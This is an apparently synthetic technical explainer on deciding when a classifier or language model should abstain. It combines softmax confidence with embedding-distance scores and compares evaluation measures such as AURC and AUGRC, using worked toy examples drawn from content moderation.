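# Combining embedding distance with model confidence to decide when a language model should abstain

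## Why would one signal not be enough to decide when to abstain?

In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. Each input gets a score that estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, and the model answers only when the score is below a threshold set by whoever runs the system. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs.

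Content moderation is a natural use for abstention. A classifier labels each post toxic or neutral, and the platform acts on most labels automatically but sends doubtful posts to human moderators. Toxicity is subjective, and mistakes in either direction do harm. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) mention legitimate posts being removed and toxic ones going unsanctioned in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*. Moderators can read only a small part of the traffic, so if the uncertainty score fills their queue with correctly labelled posts, they miss the real mistakes.

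Researchers mostly base the abstention score on either the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers or how far the input's embedding (the vector of numbers that represents it inside the network) lies from the training data. A low probability and a large distance are both reasons for doubt, but they largely point to different mistakes.

### Scores from the model's own probabilities

A neural classifier ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into one probability per class. Softmax uncertainty is one minus the largest of these, and entropy takes all of them into account:

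$$U_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

With two classes, softmax uncertainty and entropy put posts in the same order. With three, the order can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same softmax uncertainty, 0.5, but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried both scores in their hybrid method on eight text datasets and found a small but significant difference on only one.

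A text generator produces a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability that depends on the input and on the tokens before it. Sequence probability is the product of these, and perplexity is the exponential of their average negative logarithm:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

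If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token output has a sequence probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token output has 0.12, but both have a perplexity of 1.11. Abstaining on low sequence probability therefore tends to reject long outputs, whether or not they are worse than short ones.

### Scores from the embedding

For a classifier, the embedding is usually the output of the last layer before the softmax. For text generators, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) averages the final-layer vectors of the input tokens to get an input embedding, and does the same with the output tokens to get an output embedding. A distance score measures how far a new embedding is from those of a reference set, normally the training data.

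Most later work builds on the version that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed. They compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around those means. The score for an embedding $z$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

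$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues, 2023) takes the square root, which does not change the order of the inputs.

A small example shows what the covariance does. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with neutral posts clustered around (0, 0) and toxic posts around (8, 0). Suppose also that within each class the variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation. Multiplying by the inverse covariance then divides squared horizontal distances by 4 and squared vertical distances by 1.

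- Post A lies at (4, 0), halfway between the centres. Its distance to either one is 4²/4 = 4.
- Post B lies at (0, 4), straight above the neutral centre. Its distance to that centre is 0²/4 + 4²/1 = 16, and to the toxic centre 8²/4 + 4²/1 = 32. The smaller number counts, so B scores 16.

Both posts are 4 units from the neutral centre in a straight line. B's Mahalanobis distance is much larger than A's, because neutral posts rarely lie that far from the centre in B's direction. If the embeddings of a class follow a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution), the squared Mahalanobis distance to its centre follows a chi-squared distribution, a property that Venkataramanan and colleagues use in their method. In two dimensions, about 14% of neutral posts would then lie at least as far out as A, and about one in 3,000 at least as far out as B.

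Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and many of them carry no information about whether an input is unfamiliar. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, broke the distance down by direction for an image classifier facing images from a similar but different dataset. Only the 120 directions of largest variance separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The remaining directions added about the same amount to both and drowned out the difference. Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian:

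$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_c$ is the distance to the centre of class $c$, and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring labels. Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio between the embedding's probability under its best class and its probability under the training data as a whole. With embeddings from the language model BERT before fine-tuning, the change raised AUROC (the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one) from 75% to 92% on requests to a virtual assistant. After fine-tuning on the task, both versions scored about 98%.

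The subtraction can also hide an unfamiliar input, as the toy example shows. If both classes are equally common, the background Gaussian has its centre at (4, 0) and variances of 20 and 1. Post B lies 16.8 from it, so its relative distance is 16 − 16.8 = −0.8, while post A gets 4 − 0 = 4, and B no longer stands out as unfamiliar. The correction helps when unfamiliar inputs differ along the directions that separate the classes, but hurts when they differ along directions that all classes share. For generators, which have no classes, Ren and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the training embeddings and fit the background to a broad dataset such as general web text. A negative score then means that an input looks more like the training domain than like general web text.

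Other researchers questioned the Gaussian itself. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on an image classifier's embeddings and rejected normality for every class. They scale each embedding to length one and score an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training embedding:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \phi(x)/\lVert \phi(x)\rVert_2$$

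where $\phi(x)$ is the raw embedding. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, this score let through 29% of unfamiliar ones on average, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The average hides a good deal: the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five unfamiliar datasets and failed badly on the other two. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, later traced much of this unevenness to embeddings of very different lengths. Scaling them to length one improved Mahalanobis scores consistently across 44 image models, which suggests that part of the nearest-neighbour advantage came from the scaling.

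Two more variants recur in work on text. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give each class its own covariance and add the class densities into a Gaussian mixture:

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. A low density marks an unfamiliar input, so the negative logarithm of $q$ serves as the uncertainty score.

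The other variant, robust density estimation, addresses a numerical problem. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) found covariance matrices of BERT embeddings with eigenvalues as small as 10⁻¹², and inverting such a matrix multiplies noise in those directions by a trillion. The method first compresses the embeddings with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the few non-linear directions that explain most of the variance. It then estimates the covariance from the subset of examples that gives the smallest determinant, which excludes outliers. The method was built to detect texts in which an attacker had swapped words to fool a classifier, and it had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

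### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

The literature usually treats softmax uncertainty and entropy as measures of aleatoric uncertainty, and embedding distance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, through wrong labels or texts so ambiguous that careful annotators would disagree. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, because the model's training data contained few examples like the present one. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms in this sense. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

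This is an approximation. An exact split exists in Bayesian statistics, where one averages over all the networks $\omega$ that are plausible given the training data $D$:

$$H[Y \mid x, D] = I[Y; \omega \mid x, D] + \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H[Y \mid x, \omega]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the plausible networks disagree, which is the epistemic part, and the last term is their average entropy. A single trained network gives only one value of $H[Y \mid x, \omega]$. That value is a fair measure of ambiguity on familiar inputs, but it can be almost anything on unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and found that the entropy at the same unfamiliar point could be low in one network and high in another.

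Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Training shapes the embedding to separate the known classes, but ordinary training doesn't require it to preserve other differences. A network can therefore map unfamiliar inputs onto the same region as familiar ones, a failure known as feature collapse. In a test by Mukhoti and colleagues, two older architectures gave overlapping densities to handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Some distance scores also slightly reflect ambiguity. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the strong performance of robust density estimation on their text tasks to its separate covariance for each class, which makes it somewhat sensitive to class boundaries. I would therefore use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mainly as reminders of where each score is unreliable.

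### Two blind spots

Posts A and B from the toy example show what each kind of score misses. Lee and colleagues start from the fact that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce exactly the class probabilities of a softmax classifier. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds in favour of "neutral" are half the difference between the two distances. For A that is (4 − 4)/2 = 0, a probability of 0.5. For B it is (32 − 16)/2 = 8, a probability of 0.9997. B's vertical displacement adds 16 to both distances and cancels in the subtraction, so the classifier would assign the same probability if B lay a hundred units higher. Abstaining on softmax uncertainty therefore sends A to the moderator and accepts the label for B, while a distance threshold of 10 accepts the label for A and sends B to the moderator.

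The problem with B extends beyond Gaussians. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version for piecewise linear networks, including those with the common ReLU activation. Far enough from the origin, such a network is a single linear function along any given ray. The gaps between its raw class outputs then grow without limit, and for almost every direction the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. Dividing the outputs by a constant "temperature", a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, does not prevent this. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel values cannot, and it does not cover transformers because of their attention layers. It explains why high confidence is no evidence that an input resembles the training data, but it does not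 predict how often a text classifier will go wrong.

For text, the evidence is empirical. Ren and colleagues trained a summariser on BBC articles and found that its perplexity was generally lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles. Vazhentsev and colleagues report both scores for individual posts, each as the share of test posts that score lower. One hateful tweet about Ebola, which the classifier labelled as merely offensive, scored 0.30 on softmax uncertainty and 0.74 on Mahalanobis distance, so a moderator using softmax uncertainty to prioritise posts for review would have reached it late, if at all.

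The opposite failure is at least as common in moderation. The sentence "the only reason they are so successful is because they work harder than us" is labeled neutral, but the classifier classified it as toxic. Its embedding distance was an unremarkable 0.42, because the training data contained many similar sentences, but its softmax uncertainty was 0.85. The classifier also classified a crude insult as toxic when the dataset labels it neutral, with a distance of 0.16 and softmax uncertainty of 0.93. In that case the label itself seems to be wrong, and no measure of familiarity can detect that kind of noise.

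Each score also raises false alarms. For example, the classifier correctly labeled "He was really scared" as neutral, but the sentence scored 0.62 on distance and only 0.01 on softmax uncertainty.

Model confidence works better on some datasets, and embedding distance works better on others. In their 2025 study of medical texts, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured abstention on a scale where 0 is no better than abstaining at random and 1 is perfect. On diagnoses from outpatient visits, softmax uncertainty scored 0.40 and Mahalanobis distance −0.06. On predicting deaths in hospital, robust density estimation scored 0.45 and softmax uncertainty 0.38. On a small dataset for detecting anxiety, softmax uncertainty was worse than chance, at −0.29, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.11, though with error bars of about 0.15 on each. Any single score chosen in advance would have been the wrong choice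 for some of these tasks.

The 2023 paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrates the pattern with "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, one for each class. It maps the uncertainty that each method assigns across the plane. Softmax uncertainty and entropy are high in the strip between the crescents, where the classes meet, and low in distant empty regions. Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation do the reverse. The paper's own method, HUQ, merges the ranks of a density score and softmax uncertainty, and assigns high uncertainty to both the strip and the empty regions.

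### An earlier division of labour

Mukhoti and colleagues had already proposed using both signals. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, trains an ordinary softmax classifier and then fits the Gaussian mixture to its embeddings. At test time, the method checks the density first. If it is low, the input is unfamiliar and the prediction should not be trusted, regardless of the softmax output. If it is high, the softmax entropy distinguishes clear inputs from ambiguous ones. To limit feature collapse, the method uses a network with residual connections and applies spectral normalisation, which caps how strongly each layer can stretch its input. Together, these roughly preserve distances between inputs.

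One reason given for keeping two separate models is that a single mixture model, though it could in principle supply both the density and the class probabilities, generally cannot be optimised for both at once. Good class probabilities require maximising the likelihood of the labels given the embeddings, while good densities require maximising the likelihood of the embeddings.

Their clearest experiment compared ways of choosing which examples to label next from a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by density brought the classifier to 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples. Choosing by softmax entropy repeatedly selected ambiguous digits, from which the network learns little, and accuracy peaked at about 50%. Density performed less well on harder images. On photographs chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, it reached an AUROC of 59% with a standard network, compared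 with 51% for softmax entropy and 50% for guessing.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does not rank all inputs on a single scale, which a moderation queue needs. For example, it does not establish whether a slightly unfamiliar post with clear wording is more likely to be mislabelled than a familiar but ambiguous one. Vazhentsev and colleagues object that many posts fall in regions of moderate density, where softmax uncertainty is still informative, and that Mukhoti and colleagues reported no results on selective classification. The default implementation in *probly* (2026), a library of uncertainty methods, still has no total score, so selective prediction falls back on softmax entropy and ignores density when deciding whether to abstain.

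## How is a score for abstaining judged?

A moderation queue has to put all its inputs in one order, and there are dozens of ways to combine two signals into a single ranking. To compare these methods, researchers use each one to sort a labeled test set from least to most uncertain. Then, for each possible threshold, they count the mistakes among the inputs the model would answer.

Write $u_i$ for the uncertainty score of input $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. At a threshold $\tau$, coverage and selective risk are

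$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau], \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i \le \tau]}$$

Coverage grows as the threshold rises, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve always ends at the model's ordinary error rate, because at full coverage the score no longer has any influence. A good score keeps the curve low before that point. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels:

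$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ least uncertain inputs. Lower is better. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, computes AURC this way for five scores on one image classifier.

### Ten inputs in four orders

This example uses ten invented inputs, A to J (unrelated to the earlier posts A and B). The model gets three of them wrong. Each score ranks the inputs from 1 to 10, with 10 the most uncertain.

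| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Distance rank | 4 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Sum of ranks | 5 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 11 |
| Outcome | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

With softmax uncertainty, the model answers A first and gets it right, so the selective risk is 0. It then gets B wrong, which raises the risk to 1/2, and C right, which lowers it to 1/3. For each score, the table lists the input added at each step and the resulting selective risk. A perfect ordering would put all seven correct answers first.

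| Inputs answered | Softmax | Distance | Sum of ranks | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B, 1/2 | J, 0 | A, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C, 1/3 | E, 0 | E, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | D, 1/4 | A, 0 | D, 0 | 0 |
| 5 | E, 1/5 | H, 1/5 | J, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | F, 1/6 | D, 1/6 | B, 1/6 | 0 |
| 7 | G, 1/7 | G, 1/7 | F, 1/7 | 0 |
| 8 | I, 2/8 | F, 1/8 | G, 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 9 | J, 2/9 | I, 2/9 | H, 2/9 | 2/9 |
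| 10 | H, 3/10 | B, 3/10 | I, 3/10 | 3/10 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.237 | 0.116 | 0.096 | 0.065 |

For softmax, the ten risks add up to 0 + 0.500 + 0.333 + 0.250 + 0.200 + 0.167 + 0.143 + 0.250 + 0.222 + 0.300 = 2.365, and dividing by ten gives 0.237.

The sum of ranks does best of the three real scores because B and H each look safe by one signal and doubtful by the other. B is a confident mistake far from the training data, and H is a familiar but ambiguous input. Adding the ranks moves both towards the end of the order. The sum is only slightly better than distance, since its first mistake comes sixth instead of fifth and the other two mistakes come last in both orders.

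A platform that could review two posts in ten would operate at 80% coverage, where distance, the sum of ranks and the perfect ordering all leave one mistake in eight. In real evaluations too, the method with a good area under the curve can do worse at the coverage that matters. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that had a good area under the curve because it did better at coverages of 50 to 70%, but it was worse at 80%, where it was meant to operate.

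A second way to compare scores at a single point is to fix the acceptable error rate and report the coverage. If the limit is 10%, the model in the example can answer one input using softmax, four using distance, five using the sum of ranks and seven using a perfect score.

### Only the order matters

These numbers depend on the order of the scores, not their size. Heng and Soh (2025) point out in *Know When to Abstain* that applying an increasing function to a score doesn't change which inputs are accepted. AURC is therefore the same for a Mahalanobis distance, its square and its logarithm.

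Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, isn't used to judge the score either. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a test set and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every input. The usual calibration error is zero, but the score can't separate any mistake from a correct answer. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) use a similar example in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. Rabanser (2025) concludes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix errors in the ranking.

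Rescaling that is harmless for a single score can do harm when two scores are added together. In the example, squaring the distance ranks before adding them to the softmax ranks puts the ten inputs in exactly the distance order, because the squares outweigh the softmax ranks. The AURC is then 0.116 instead of 0.096.

Pooling scores from several models causes a similar problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) covers five versions of a classifier, each with its own temperature, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing in all five. The AURC of the pooled predictions can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate AURCs.

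Ties also need a rule, because an evaluator could otherwise improve the result by listing the correct answers first. Gogulapati takes the expected risk over random orders within each tied group. F and G tie in the example, but both are correct, so their order has no effect.

### Comparing results across models and datasets

AURC depends on the model as well as the score. On average, abstaining at random leaves the error rate unchanged at every coverage, so a random score's AURC equals the model's error rate. A model that is wrong on 5% of inputs therefore has an AURC of 0.05 with a random score, which is better than the 0.065 of the perfect ordering above.

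This is harmless when researchers compare scores on the same predictions, as they do with most ways of combining distance with confidence after training. It matters when a method changes the model, for instance by adding dropout. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended AURC partly because it includes the model's accuracy. They worried that a method could look good on a measure of detection alone by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes were easy to detect.

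Excess AURC, or E-AURC, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering. It was meant to isolate the quality of the score, but it still varies with the error rate. On a large test set, a random score has an excess of about 0.09 if the model errs on 10% of inputs and 0.25 if it errs on 30%. Normalised AURC goes further and divides by the distance between random and perfect:

$$\mathrm{nAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{AURC}}{\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

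After this rescaling, random abstention scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. In the example, softmax scores 0.27, distance 0.78 and the sum of ranks 0.87. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) compares nine measures, finds that they often disagree, and credits the rescaling to Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025). Rescaling makes scores easier to compare across datasets, but it doesn't make scores from small datasets more reliable. With only three mistakes in the example, swapping two neighbours in the queue lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.78.

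"Right" and "wrong" are often too coarse for generated text, so researchers grade each output, for instance by its overlap with a reference summary, and plot the average grade of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. This quality-versus-abstention curve need not rise steadily. With the sum of ranks, accuracy in the example rises from 70% without abstention to 88% after two inputs are withheld. It then falls to 83% after four, because the next two, F and G, were right, and reaches 100% after B, which was wrong, is withheld too.

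The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, compares areas under such a curve:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If each answer is graded as either right or wrong and the area covers the whole curve, PRR equals normalised AURC. A negative PRR means that abstaining at random would work better. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), sequence probability has a PRR of 0.74 for the language model Qwen3-14B on the TriviaQA dataset. Mutual information, another uncertainty score, has a PRR of 0.20 on TriviaQA and −0.16 on the NCQA dataset.

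Papers also differ in how they compute the area, often without saying so. In the 2023 paper that introduced HUQ, Vazhentsev and colleagues report areas from 8.55 on one toxicity dataset to 6,299 on Amazon reviews. An average error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so these are apparently sums over the test set. The sum for softmax in the ten-input example would be 2.365, and it would be roughly ten times as large with ten times as many similar inputs. Comparisons within a dataset remain valid, but an improvement of 50 points on one dataset can't be compared with an improvement of 5 on another.

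Some evaluations also score only half of the curve. In their 2025 medical-text study, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues score both the first half and the whole. For predicting deaths in hospital, HUQ leads on the whole curve, but Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, is slightly ahead on the first half. "First half" is ambiguous because a curve drawn against coverage starts with the most confident inputs, while one drawn against abstention starts with the full test set. In the example, the sum of ranks is perfect up to 50% coverage and exactly as good as distance from 60% upwards.

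An undocumented cut-off in the curve can change which method scores best. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a result about a yes-or-no flag for language models' chains of reasoning. The flag marked 73.7% of the chains as reliable and left the rest tied. It was unclear whether the original result measured the area under the curve only up to that coverage, so the reproduction computed it both ways. For one of the models, the flag beat the simple baselines only on the truncated curve.

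### How much should a confident mistake count?

AURC gives mistakes very different weights. If $r$ is a mistake's place in the queue, counted from the most confident input, it contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

In the example, a mistake in second place adds 0.193 to the AURC, and a mistake in tenth place adds 0.010. B alone accounts for four fifths of softmax's AURC.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a flaw. Jaeger is one of the paper's authors, so the recommendation of AURC lasted about two years. Their alternative replaces selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all inputs that the model both answers and gets wrong. Abstentions stay in the denominator, so an accepted mistake always adds $1/N$, however few inputs the model has answered. The area under the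 new curve is AUGRC. It has a simple relation to accuracy and to error AUROC, the probability that a random mistake gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct answer:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot \mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

The ten inputs contain 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one mistake and one correct answer. Softmax misorders 7 of them, distance misorders 3, and the sum of ranks misorders 2. Their error AUROCs are therefore 0.67, 0.86 and 0.90. A perfect ordering has an AUGRC of 0.045 and each misordered pair adds 0.01, so their AUGRCs are 0.115, 0.075 and 0.065.

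AURC and AUGRC can rank two scores differently. Suppose a fourth score puts the mistakes in fifth, sixth and eighth place. It has 8 misordered pairs, one more than softmax, so its AUGRC is worse, at 0.125. But its AURC is much better, at 0.183 against 0.237 for softmax, because no mistake comes near the front.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on real images. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but AURC rated it worse because it made a few confident mistakes. The first four of its 446 mistakes produced the main peaks in its curve, and those four images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets. Toxicity labels are at least as noisy as image labels, so this is also a concern for moderation.

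Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC for their malware study but kept E-AURC because they wanted to emphasise confident mistakes, which stay accepted as the threshold tightens, so no analyst sees them. In their data the two measures mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on selective prediction for rare diseases, notes that when two scores rank the predictions of the same model, AUGRC must put the scores in the same order as error AUROC, because accuracy is fixed. Reporting both measures therefore adds no independent evidence.

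For a platform that automates most of its labels, Traub and colleagues have the stronger argument. At 90% coverage, an accepted mistake does the same harm whether it was ranked first or eightieth. AURC treats the two differently mainly because it also averages over coverages of 5 or 10%, where such a platform would never operate. Someone who wants to answer only the safest tenth of inputs has much more reason to worry about mistakes at the top of the ranking, and AURC gives those mistakes more weight.

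### Detecting shift and detecting errors

Many results for distance scores measure how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. For example, Mahalanobis distance reached 98% AUROC on this task with requests to a virtual assistant. A moderator couldn't tell from that figure how many mistakes the score would catch.

Jaeger and colleagues explain the difference between detecting shifts and detecting errors with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. A picture of an ape breed missing from the training data is a shifted input, but the classifier may well label it correctly. In a test of shift detection, a method gets credit for flagging this picture and for passing a familiar picture that the classifier got wrong. The two tasks coincide only when the shift brings in a new class, such as meerkats, because then every answer on a shifted input is wrong.

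Suppose that B, F, G and I in the example come from a new source. They have the four largest distances, so distance detects the shift perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A moderator who reads those four inputs finds two mistakes and two correct answers, and H goes through without review.

When Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research traditions on the same task of catching mistakes, the plain maximum softmax probability performed best overall. Their test sets included corrupted images, unseen subclasses and unseen classes. (The share of shifted inputs in a test set also affects which signal wins.)

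The malware study by Herzog and colleagues tested CADE, a drift-detection method that flags Android apps far from the centre of every known class. On apps from July 2022 to December 2024, the classifier's mistakes were concentrated at small distances, even though malware's constant change would seem to make it ideal for a distance score. The new apps that the classifier got wrong looked like ordinary apps in its embedding.

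### From an order to a threshold

Even a perfect ranking of inputs by uncertainty doesn't determine when a model should abstain. An input can be ranked 8th out of 10 in a finished test set, but a live system receives one input at a time and has to compare its score with a threshold.

If the constraint is staff time, the threshold can be set from past scores without labels. Herzog and colleagues simulate an operator who can review about 400 apps a month. At the start of each month, they choose the threshold that would have sent an average of 400 apps a month to review over the previous six months. They update it monthly because, with a fixed threshold, the number of reviews drifts further from the quota as the apps change. This controls the workload but not the error rate. For most classifiers, abstaining even lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the accepted apps,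 because it withheld too many correct malware detections relative to the mistakes it removed.

If the constraint is an error rate, the operator needs labelled examples that were not used to build the score. Gogulapati fixes a grid of candidate thresholds in advance and counts the mistakes each one accepts in a separate set of calibration images. A threshold qualifies only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate is below the target. The bound is strict because it covers all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size in the experiment. For a 5% target, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images to qualify, even if none of them is a mistake. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold on entropy qualified and accepted 85% of the test images, with an observed error rate of 2%. With 250, no threshold on the study's simple distance score qualified at 5%. The experiment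 used clean images and a single training run, and the guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution.

The right threshold also depends on what a mistake costs, which all the measures above ignore when they count every mistake as 1. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, had language models compare 15,000 questions in groups of four and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. From these judgements they derived a cost $L$ for each question. If a correct answer is worth 1, and refusing a question that has an answer costs $C_R$, the model should answer when its probability $p$ of being right satisfies

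$$p - (1-p)L \ge -C_R, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}$$

If the penalty for refusing is 2, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 0.50 if the penalty for a mistake is 5, or at least 0.86 if that penalty is 20. The size of the score matters again here, because input B's rank sum of 12 places it in the queue but can't be compared with 0.86 until someone has used labelled data to estimate how often the model answers inputs with that sum correctly.

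## What would the best possible combination look like?

The best possible score for deciding when to abstain is the probability that the answer is right, which an operator also needs to weigh wrong answers against abstentions. Combining confidence with embedding distance is worthwhile only if the two together estimate this probability better than either does alone. Heng and Soh reach the same conclusion about the best score by treating abstention as a statistical test, and then work out when existing scores can already serve as the ideal one.

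### Correct answers at the lowest price in mistakes

Each input comes with two hypotheses: the model's answer is right, or it is wrong. Abstaining on a right answer wastes it, and accepting a wrong one lets a mistake through. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, identifies the rule that lets through the fewest mistakes for a given share of wasted answers. Write $p_c(x)$ for the density of the inputs that the model handles correctly, meaning how common inputs like $x$ are among them, and $p_w(x)$ for the density of those it handles wrongly. The best rule answers the inputs with the highest ratio

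$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

Any increasing function of this ratio gives the same order. One such function is the chance $q(x)$ that the answer is right, because Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's overall accuracy, the same for every input. This order has the lowest expected risk at every coverage, so it wins on both AURC and AUGRC.

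The two densities describe the inputs that the system will receive in use. A shifted input belongs to $p_c$ if the model answers it correctly and to $p_w$ otherwise, so the definition doesn't need to treat shift separately. But because the densities include shifted inputs, nobody can compute the ratio from the training data alone.

A hypothetical example shows when embedding distance contributes to the best possible combination. Two platforms each receive 2,000 posts. On both, the classifier's confidence is either 0.9 or 0.6, and each post is either near the training data or far from it.

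| Confidence | Distance | Posts | Right, first platform | Right, second platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | near | 800 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.9 | far | 200 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.6 | near | 200 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.6 | far | 800 | 60% | 55% |

On both platforms the classifier makes mistakes more often on far posts than on near ones, at rates of 34% against 16% on the first and 42% against 8% on the second. But on the first platform this is only because the classifier tends to have low confidence on far posts. Among posts on that platform with the same confidence, distance makes no difference to the error rate.

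On the second platform, the first row holds 760 of the 1,500 correct answers and 40 of the 500 mistakes, so its ratio is 0.507/0.08 = 6.3. The other rows have ratios of 0.8, 1.3 and 0.4. Under the best rule, the model therefore answers near posts with a confidence of 0.6 before far posts with a confidence of 0.9.

Suppose each platform sends 800 posts to moderators and labels the other 1,200 automatically, choosing at random among tied posts. The expected numbers of mistakes are:

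| Order by | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 180 | 180 |
| Distance | 228 | 164 |
| Chance of being right | 180 | 140 |

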